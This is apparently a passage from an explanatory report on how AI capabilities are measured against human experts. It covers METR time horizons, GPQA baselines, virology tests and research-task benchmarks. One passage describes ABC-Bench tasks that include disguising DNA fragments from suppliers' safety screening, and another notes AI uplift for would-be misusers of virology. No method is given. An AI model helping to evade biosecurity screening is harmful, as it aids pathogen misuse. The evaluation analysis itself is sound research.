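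For an employer who needs a model to succeed 98% of the time, the formula would give a horizon of 120 ÷ 49, or about two and a half minutes. But the curve is least trustworthy at its ends. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contained in early 2026. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

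Because the same two numbers describe the whole curve, failures on easy tasks can also affect the 50% horizon in odd ways. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply through the long tasks, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found hardly any increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

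A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take professionals, not by how long an AI can work on its own, and many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work. The page put GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

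### Horizons from 2025 to November 2026

When Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025, the best horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had doubled roughly every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029 if the trend continued, and that it could do so in 2027 if the faster growth since 2024 lasted.

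METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 losing 35% and GPT-5 gaining 55%. The models were the same, so most of the difference came from the choice of tasks, along with some random variation between runs.

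Models almost immediately became too capable for this suite to measure reliably. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, did not take that number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its results page that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

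| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Time Horizon 1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
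| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row includes a correction METR made in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the rows just above it would also be somewhat lower if corrected.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the original paper. METR also tested skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises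 a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, where models remained weaker.

A 27-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach one month in the second half of 2027, nearly two years earlier than the central estimate from March 2025.

The 27 hours should not be read as the next point after Opus 4.6's 12 hours, though. About nine months separate the two, and on trend the best models' horizon would have doubled two and a half times in that period, to nearly 70 hours. Either progress was slower than the trend, or the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. METR's analysis gives some support to the last explanation. When METR left out the 34 tasks with publicly available material, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to just over 7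 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on five of them.

### When experts estimate the time

METR estimates the longest task times instead of measuring them, probably because measuring them would take so much skilled work. If half of all attempts fail, getting four successful times for a 27-hour task would take about eight people and 216 hours. For comparison, all the human attempts in the 2025 paper totaled 2,529 hours.

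A researcher's careful estimate of a task's length is almost as informative as one timed attempt. From tasks that several people had completed, METR calculated that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, meaning the time a typical baseliner would need. For researchers' estimates, the factor was about four. Measurements become much more accurate only when more people are timed. By METR's model, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length.

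If a researcher estimates that a task takes 20 hours, the same calculation suggests an 80% chance that it really takes between 5 and 80 hours. Even that range may be too narrow, because METR could check estimates only on tasks that someone had also completed under timed conditions, and few of the very long tasks had been.

A task can end up among the longest in the suite because it is long or because someone overestimated it, so random errors like these probably make the times at the top of the range too high on average. That would make the best models' horizons too high as well. METR's best guess is that removing the noise would lower those horizons by around 30%, although it could not rule out anything between no change and 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers them by only 10% to 15%, so a few extreme overestimates can't fully explain the long horizons.

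Outside software, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers write the 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents* and estimate how long each would take a professional. These contributors averaged 12.9 years of experience. Experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, without having written or reviewed them. The estimates for those 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 33% because they compare the measured times with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. The comparison should use the estimates for the same tasks, since the sampled tasks were a little shorter than the rest.

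An error of 24% is small compared with the factor of four for METR's individual estimates, but it is an average over 96 tasks, so large errors in both directions could cancel out. It also comes from tasks of one or two hours, and people who estimate those well may be much worse at estimating longer projects.

Doing the tasks also uncovered a minor problem with the instructions, the marking criteria or the recorded details in 10% of them. Someone who made an estimate just by reading the instructions would have missed some of these problems.

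### Leaving out the people who failed

METR calculates task lengths only from the times of people who succeeded. On HCAST, 286 of roughly 460 attempts succeeded, or 62%. The paper's main text gives the same 286 successes but out of 558 attempts across HCAST and RE-Bench, which would make the success rate about half.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, one in two hours and the other in three, while the other two give up after six. METR's rule gives a length of about 2.4 hours, which is clearly too low because half of the people worked more than twice that long without finishing. But if those two had stopped after 20 minutes because they were bored, their attempts would provide almost no evidence about the task, and 2.4 hours would be a reasonable estimate.

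Many of METR's failures seem to have been of the second kind. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for no obvious reason. METR's pay scheme made this worse by rewarding success, which was meant to produce as many successful times as possible. A contractor who got stuck could earn more by guessing quickly or switching to a more promising task. Kwa and colleagues didn't want to treat these decisions as evidence of difficulty, because an AI agent has no other task to switch to.

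Leaving out every failure still overstates how well the baseliners did. Some must have failed because the task was hard, and this was more likely on long tasks, where they often succeeded less than half of the time. Kwa and colleagues accept that their estimates of how long these tasks take are probably too low.

An alternative is survival analysis, which statisticians developed for medical studies that end before every patient has died. It treats a failed attempt of six hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%, so a horizon of five hours would become 6.4 to 7.4 hours. The best figure probably lies between the results of the two methods, because leaving out failed attempts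 ignores real failures, while survival analysis may count people who lost interest.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their formula to the baseliners, as if they were another AI model. The baseliners' horizon came out at around 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with the AI figures. Such a comparison would put o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in the paper, ahead of the professionals whose times made up the scale.

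Even so, METR's professionals did not always succeed at eight-hour tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at half of them, which may be about as often as the professionals did, or more often. The common assumption that such a model is half as reliable as a professional is therefore mistaken. To call it better or worse than an expert, an evaluator needs to know how often people succeed as well as how long they take, and must pay them in a way that gives them a reason to keep going.

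### Contractors and maintainers

METR's baseliners usually have low context, meaning they know how to program but have never seen the particular project. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers, who know its code well, resolved them as part of their normal work. Contractors from METR's pool of baseliners and three AI models then attempted the same issues. A maintainer scored each repair 1 if the project could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had only minor flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

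The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Two of the issues show what happened:

| | Missing file when drawing a chart | Change to a statistical procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Contractor's time | 81 minutes | 113 minutes |
| Contractor's score | 1 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, average score | 0.35 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | 0.45 | 0 |
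| o1, average score | 0.875 | 0 |

A maintainer fixed the missing file in five minutes, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged well below the score for an acceptable repair. On another issue, the three models' 31 attempts earned a total of about a quarter of a point.

This is hard to explain if the maintainer's time is the right measure of difficulty. A model with a horizon of 40 minutes and a β of 1 should succeed on 89% of attempts at a five-minute task but only 33% at an 81-minute one. For the statistical change, the formula predicts 67% from the maintainer's time and 26% from the contractor's, and none of the 15 AI attempts succeeded. o1's good result on the missing file is an exception, since it fits the shorter time better. Across all the issues, Kwa and colleagues found that the models did worse than maintainers' times would predict but about as well as contractors' times would.

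This makes sense because an AI agent opening a project for the first time is in the same position as the contractor. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. A manager who hears that a model can do "eight hours of work" may instead picture a full day's output from an employee who already knows the project, and who could finish the same task in a couple of hours.

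A horizon probably exceeds a maintainer's time by a larger factor on shorter tasks. The contractor took 16 times as long as the maintainer on the shorter issue and less than six times as long on the other, but the differences were similar, at 76 and 93 minutes. A contractor may need about an hour and a half to get to know an unfamiliar project, whatever the size of the repair. METR saw a similar but smaller effect in recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

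The two explanations lead to very different interpretations of the latest results. If contractors always take 5 to 18 times as long, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. If they only need an extra hour and a half at the start, it corresponds to more than 25 hours. The truth is probably in between, since larger tasks usually involve more of the project and so give contractors more to learn. Two issues from one small project are too little evidence to decide between them. An evaluator could learn much more by giving maintainers and contractors the same ten-hour task.

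### Which errors change the trend

Most of these problems affect the length of a horizon more than its doubling time. Suppose every human time in the suite is five times too long. Dividing each t by five lowers every log t by log 5. The formula depends only on the difference between log h and log t, so the fitted log h also falls by log 5 and the predictions don't change. Every model's horizon becomes one fifth as long. Horizons of 10 and 20 hours, for example, become 2 and 4 hours, so the later model is still one doubling ahead.

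On a chart of log h against release date, the line moves down without changing its slope. AI reaches any given horizon log₂(5), or about 2.3, doublings later than the chart suggested, which is about eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table gives the delay for other errors, along with the longer delays implied by the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

| Error in the horizons | Size | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
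|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring failed attempts | 28% to 47% | 1.3 to 2 months | 2.5 to 3.9 months |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Contractors instead of maintainers, smallest gap | 5 times | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| Contractors instead of maintainers, largest gap | 18 times | 15 months | 29 months |

The errors don't all bias the horizons in the same direction. Counting failed attempts would make horizons longer, so AI would have reached each level earlier than the chart shows. Using maintainers' times would make horizons shorter.

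ErnestScribbler's reanalysis confirms that the trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. The table's second row comes from this reanalysis and shows that horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter if every human time were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Including the uncertainty about human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

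Someone who wants to know when AI will manage month-long projects can therefore tolerate a twofold error in the human baseline. Because progress has sped up, that error now shifts the forecast by about half as many months as it did in the 2025 paper. But faster progress doesn't help a company deciding whether today's model can take over a day's work from its staff, since a fivefold error is still the difference between eight hours and a little over an hour and a half.

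The doubling time does change if the proportional error in the human times varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, and the proportional difference was largest on the easiest repairs. Underestimating the times for easy tasks lowered the horizons of weaker models, which depend on those tasks, and so made progress look faster than it was. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates may explain part of the gap.

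Differences in skill between baseliners could have the opposite effect. Suppose a typical baseliner would take one hour on an easy task and 16 hours on a hard one, but METR's time for the hard task comes from someone twice as fast, who needs only eight. A model that progresses from the easy task to the hard one has improved by four doublings, but METR's scale shows three. If the whole suite were distorted in this way, a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 2.7 months.

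This could happen even if METR assigned people to tasks at random, because the strongest baseliners are most likely to finish a hard task, and only those who finish count. The pay scheme adds to the effect because someone who doubts they can finish has good reason to try something else. Kwa and colleagues accept that they may be underestimating the pace of progress if the times for the longest tasks are the most misleading.

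Estimated times can be wrong in a similar way, in either direction. If researchers overestimate the times for long tasks by more than those for short ones, they overstate the best models' horizons and progress looks faster than it is. METR acknowledges that such errors could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of its longer tasks had no human baseline.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, and asked METR for it. Many tasks have times from more than one baseliner, so METR could identify who tends to be faster on the same task and check whether those people account for more of the successes on its longest tasks.

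## Whose performance counts as the expert baseline

METR's results depend heavily on whether it times a contractor or a maintainer, though both may be good programmers. Evaluations that compare scores instead of times have the same problem. "Above expert level" means above the people the evaluator recruited, on the questions it gave them.

### Population, sample and specialism

The target population is the group a claim is about, such as everyone with a doctorate in biology. The sample is the people who actually take the test. If a claim is about biologists in general but the sample is a dozen freelancers who happened to be available, the claim depends on those freelancers being typical of biologists.

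Evaluators also have to decide how closely to match people to questions. "Experts in the field" could mean biologists answering biology questions, virologists answering virology questions, or virologists who grow influenza in cell cultures answering questions about that work. Each narrower match leaves fewer people to recruit, and those people usually score higher.

Experts described only by their degree can differ widely in experience. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark paper from December 2025, uses "PhD scientists" for a group that includes doctoral candidates, so the term covers both a first-year doctoral student and a professor with thirty years of research.

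### GPQA and the phrase "PhD-level"

Much of the talk about "PhD-level" AI goes back to GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It consists of very hard, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and then two other experts in the same field tried each one, as did three skilled "non-experts" with full access to Google.

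The experts scored 65%. The non-experts scored 34%, not much better than the 25% they could expect from guessing, although they spent over half an hour on each question. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA* describes the non-experts as experts working outside their own domain, such as a physicist answering a chemistry question. The gap of 31 percentage points therefore comes mostly from specialist knowledge, not level of education. A model that scored 50% would have been about halfway between highly educated scientists working outside their field and those working within it.

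In a blog post hosted by NYU, one of GPQA's creators discusses the 65% agreement between experts and the answer key. An expert can disagree with the key because the expert made a mistake or because the question is faulty. The creators read the experts' explanations and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises the figure from 65% to 74%. The other 26% could be faulty questions, or sound questions on which the expert never noticed the mistake.

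Most published results now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Both experts had to answer each question correctly, or one if the other had made a clear mistake. No more than one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly. This rule removes many faulty questions, but it also guarantees that the original experts score at least 50% and the original non-experts at most 33%, whatever their real abilities.

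OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs for Diamond in 2024, when it launched its o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The benchmark therefore has at least four expert baselines:

| Expert baseline | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original experts | Full set |
| 74% | Original experts, not counting mistakes they acknowledged | Full set |
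| 81% | Original experts | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | New experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |

The 81% comes from LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark data. It overestimates what experts can do, because Diamond's creators chose the questions partly by whether the same experts had answered them correctly. Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. If the creators keep only the questions that both experts got right, the original experts score 100% on that subset, but new experts would still average 65%. OpenAI's figure avoids this problem and is the best of the four for judging a model's score on Diamond.

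People often mix these figures up. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives 65% and 34% as the scores on Diamond, though they are the scores on the full set. *FrontierScience* compares GPT-4's 39% in 2023 with an expert baseline of 70%, which is closer to the score of OpenAI's later experts than to those of the original ones. GPT-4 scored far below all four expert figures, so the mix-up doesn't change the conclusion there. But a model that scored 72% would be above expert level by two of the figures and below it by the other two.

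The first model to outscore OpenAI's experts was close to that range. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77% on a single attempt at each question, with 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. The announcement doesn't break down the experts' score by subject, so o1 may have beaten the physicists easily while losing to the chemists. OpenAI concluded only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, but "PhD-level" still became a popular description of AI models.

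By September 2026, the best model had reached 95.5%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores are so close together. Models now clearly outperform PhD holders on these questions, whichever baseline one uses.

The last few points are harder to interpret. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A score of 95.5% means nine wrong answers, so if 16 questions are invalid, the model must have matched the answer key on at least seven of them.

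A model can give the intended answer to a flawed question without cheating. In one physics question, the writer misused a technical term and got a coefficient wrong, but an expert who tried it noted that a solver could find the intended answer by elimination. The creator argues in a post on the NYU site that once models pass the share of sound questions, further gains increasingly come from predicting the writers' mistakes. A model may also have seen the answers in training, since the questions are public.

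### Virologists answering questions about their own work

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, matches people to questions much more closely. Its 322 questions describe practical laboratory problems, often with a photograph, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The questions were written by virologists, who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and nearly six years on average. Other experts reviewed every question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

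SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged only 22.1% on the test, even though each received questions chosen to fit the areas of expertise they said they had. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had received. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

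SecureBio says that 68 experts contributed questions, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* mentions 57. SecureBio's announcement doesn't give the number of virologists who took the test, which is a separate figure. The strength of the 94% result depends on that number, because beating 47 people out of 50 is much stronger evidence than beating 16 out of 17.

The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, so forgotten facts can't fully explain their low scores. The marking explains more, because each question listed 4 to 10 statements and experts had to pick all the correct ones and no others, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, gets all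 five right on just 22% of questions. With 85% accuracy per statement, the score doubles to 44%. A model can therefore score twice as high as the experts with a fairly modest lead in accuracy on individual statements.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some of these questions to ten people without a background in biology, including graduates in English and film. These novices had internet access and up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the virologists, but scored 5% without AI. The test therefore measures something that virologists have and other people lack. With access to AI models, the novices scored 28%, slightly more than the virologists.

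SecureBio's newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test also tailors the questions to each expert. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the human reference on this test as 31%, just above the median expert's score, and the scores of the models it compares as between 48% and 61%.

### Doctorates and their equivalents

AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, on topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools. Its baselines, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, come from a broader group of PhD holders and "equivalent professionals". Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and by 2025 they exceeded it by up to 60%.

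That 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%), not 98%. It still missed about two fifths of the marks, though a reader who knows only that models are "60% better than PhD-level experts" could easily imagine a nearly perfect result.

Counting equivalents alongside PhD holders could also have changed the baseline. A specialist in biosecurity policy, for example, may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens without ever having troubleshot a failed experiment. Suppose a quarter of the biology baseliners were policy specialists who averaged 20%, and the rest were PhD holders who averaged 44%. The combined baseline would be 38%, as published. The model beat that baseline by 60%, but it would beat the PhD holders alone by only 38%. AISI could settle the matter by publishing each group's size and average score.

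### Biologists who can program

Some tasks need two kinds of expertise. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biosecurity-related tasks that combine biology with programming: designing DNA fragments, disguising fragments from the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The people who set the human baseline needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years in Python. Liu and colleagues checked their CVs.

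Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task. They averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on evading the screening and 20% on the robot. Every model that attempted a task beat the median baseliner on it.

On fragment design, that median was probably zero. Kimi K2.5 averaged 75%, more than twice the human average, but ranked only at the 58th percentile, so five of the twelve baseliners did at least as well. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on the attempts it didn't refuse and ranked at the 92nd percentile, so one baseliner must also have got full marks. These percentiles and the published mean and standard error are consistent with seven baseliners scoring zero, four scoring about 75% and one scoring 100%.

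If this reconstruction is right, no expert scored close to the 33% average. The five people who could do the task averaged 80%, which is a better baseline for judging whether AI matches a competent specialist. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly below that baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 94%, scores well above it.

Some of the people who failed may have been good biologists. Liu and colleagues note that experts normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing a Python program, and that several submissions contained coding errors. They corrected simple mistakes such as wrong indentation, but not faulty logic. They acknowledge that there is "no consensus" on who counts as an expert, and recommend testing other groups.

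### Predicting experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts got about 20% right, and the models got between 14% and 26%.

The expert group included people whose highest degree was a bachelor's. The published percentages fit a group of 39 people, of whom 29 had doctorates, seven had master's degrees and three had bachelor's degrees. Those last three can't have changed the result much, though critics might object to calling them experts. If everyone answered the same number of questions and those three got every one wrong, the other 36 would still have averaged only 21.7%.

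The experts' specialisms are a bigger concern. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched experts to 33 subfields so that people answered questions in their area of active research. But the percentages imply that only seven of the 39 experts were mainly physicists, and the test covers nine subfields of physics. Zoology is even listed as a matching specialism for optics, quantum physics and particle physics. This may be a clerical error, or the person may have had a second field, but some matches were clearly loose.

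In chemistry, the experts scored 9%. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score about 10%, assuming chemistry had the same mix of formats as the whole test and four options per multiple-choice question. A model that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily shown any skill at predicting chemistry experiments.

The experts knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very feasible. The models' accuracy barely changed with their own feasibility ratings. A researcher deciding which experiments to skip would therefore be better off relying on the experts, even though some models scored higher.

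### How the definitions compare

The table below sets these groups beside the professionals METR timed and those whose work OpenAI used in GDPval.

| Evaluation | Required credential | Years of experience | Number of people | Field matching | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, full set | Expert in the subject | Not given | Two per question | Same field | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's experts | PhD | Not given | Not given | Not given | Just under 70% |
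| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert virologist | Not given for baseliners | Not given | Questions tailored to each person's declared areas | 22.1% |
| AISI biology and chemistry | PhD or equivalent | At least 4 in one example of an equivalent | Not given | Relevant topics | 38% and 48% |
| ABC-Bench | PhD or equivalent | At least 1 in molecular biology and 2 in Python | 9 to 13 per task | Similar field | 33%, 22% and 20% |
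| SciPredict | No minimum degree given; three quarters had doctorates | Not given | Probably 39 | By subfield, sometimes loosely | About 20% |
| METR (HCAST) | Relevant professional skills | About 5 on average | Roughly 460 attempts | By profession | 62% of attempts succeeded |
| GDPval | Professional in the occupation | At least 4, and 14 on average | One person's work per task | Same occupation | None, because graders compare work directly |

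The scores don't show which group is more expert in its field, because each group took a different test. A virologist who scored 22% may be far more expert in virology than a chemist who scored 48% is in chemistry.

### What a score of 40% can mean

If experts score 40% on a test and a model scores 60%, what the model has achieved depends on why the experts lost the remaining points.

If the questions are sound but go beyond what specialists know, the model can do things that specialists can't. This is the most impressive interpretation, and it makes "above expert level" literally true. The phrase needs some care when the answer is close to unknowable, as with many of the experiments in SciPredict. A model that scores 26% there, against 20% for people, guesses slightly better but is still wrong about three quarters of the time.

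The experts may instead have answered questions outside their specialism. If they score 80% on the fifth of the test that they know well and 30% on the rest, their average is 40%. A model that scores 60% on every topic beats that average but does much worse than a specialist would on questions in their own field. "Above expert level" then means above a well-educated scientist often working outside their field. This mismatch probably accounts for part of AISI's 38%, since few biologists know both laboratory techniques and computational tools well.

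When a question has more than one defensible answer but the answer key contains only one, the score partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the key. SecureBio describes its answer key as the consensus of a few virologists, and suggests that models do well because their training data reflects what experts collectively think. Predicting that consensus is useful because it is usually good advice. But a test marked this way can't identify an expert who is right when the consensus is wrong.

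Wrong answer keys lower the scores of people who answer correctly, but they would have to be very common to explain a score of 40% on their own. On a four-option test, experts who know 80% of the answers would score 40% only if about 55% of the keys were wrong. Smaller error rates still matter when the gap between people and models is small, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in a prominent mathematics benchmark. Correcting them raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar.

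A real test usually has several of these problems at once. The questions on the Virology Capabilities Test were closely matched to the experts, so lack of specialism is a weaker explanation for their low score, though the NYU post points out that even experts in the same subfield can know different things. The novices' score of 5% shows that the answer key isn't arbitrary. Difficult questions and strict marking probably account for most of the experts' low score, and ambiguous questions for some of it.

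Evaluators could learn more by giving each question to three specialists separately. If all three give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, evaluators can let them discuss the question. Agreement on the keyed answer after that would suggest the question was hard but fair, while continued disagreement would suggest it was ambiguous.

Models can help with this checking. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. That is a good reason for a person to recheck them, though the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

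### One specialist against every specialism

Evaluators usually compare a model with individual people, because people take tests individually and a claim about "an expert" is about one person. But the model answers questions from every specialism, which no individual can do well. Suppose three virologists, each from a different branch of virology, take a test that covers the three branches equally. Each scores 60% in their own branch and 15% in the other two, or 30% overall. A model scores 45% in every branch, so it beats all three virologists overall but loses to each of them in their own branch. If the evaluator sent every question to the virologist who specializes in that branch, the expert baseline would be 60%.

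Breadth is also a capability, so the whole-test comparison is less unfair than it seems. SecureBio's announcement, written by a virologist, describes how doctoral students took pictures of failed experiments to several colleagues, each of whom had spent between two and twenty years on variations of a particular technique. A model offers something like all of those conversations in one place. This is most valuable to people who have no such colleagues, including those who might use the help to cause harm.

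The reply is right if the claim is about breadth. The claim "it knows more virology than any one virologist" doesn't require matched questions, but "it gives better advice on growing influenza than an influenza specialist" does. The Virology Capabilities Test supports something close to the second claim, because o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions chosen for them. AISI's baselines are better support for the first, because AISI matches people to topics only broadly.

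Breadth matters most when a project needs several specialties in succession. Suppose someone in the three-branch example needs a correct answer from each branch, and the answers are independent. The model gets all three right 9% of the time, a virologist working alone about 1%, and the three virologists working together 22%. The model is far better than any one expert but less than half as reliable as the team, so its value depends on whether the person using it could have assembled such a team.

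## How time limits, tools, pay and averaging change the expert baseline

After finding the right specialists, evaluators must decide how much time to give them, which tools to allow, how much to pay them and how to combine their results. Any of these decisions can turn a win for the AI into a loss on the same tasks.

### Time limits

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is a clear example of how much time matters. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning research problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the same computing time and scoring rules.

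With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Depending on the time limit, a journalist could have reported that AI was four times as good as the experts or half as good. The experts' 32-hour score is also the best of four separate attempts, because each expert worked for only eight hours. One person working for 32 hours might have done better or worse.

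In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over a longer period. They asked people and models to reproduce the results of recent machine learning papers without the original code, and graded the work against long lists of weighted requirements. OpenAI's o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the people scored 41.4% on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1, whose longest run lasted 36 hours.

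The study's design partly explains the model's early lead. The human scores for the first few hours come from snapshots of work by people who knew they had at least a week, so they could spend an afternoon reading the paper before writing any code. With a two-hour deadline, they would probably have submitted something rough. The design also helped the people, because they worked part-time over as much as four weeks, and any ideas they had between sessions didn't count toward their logged hours.

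Newer models have largely removed the human advantage at long time limits, at least on problems where a program can score the work quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well experts and models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. The expert or model proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the cycle repeated until it reached 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

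Recent models also make better use of the later hours. After the thirtieth hour of chip time, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

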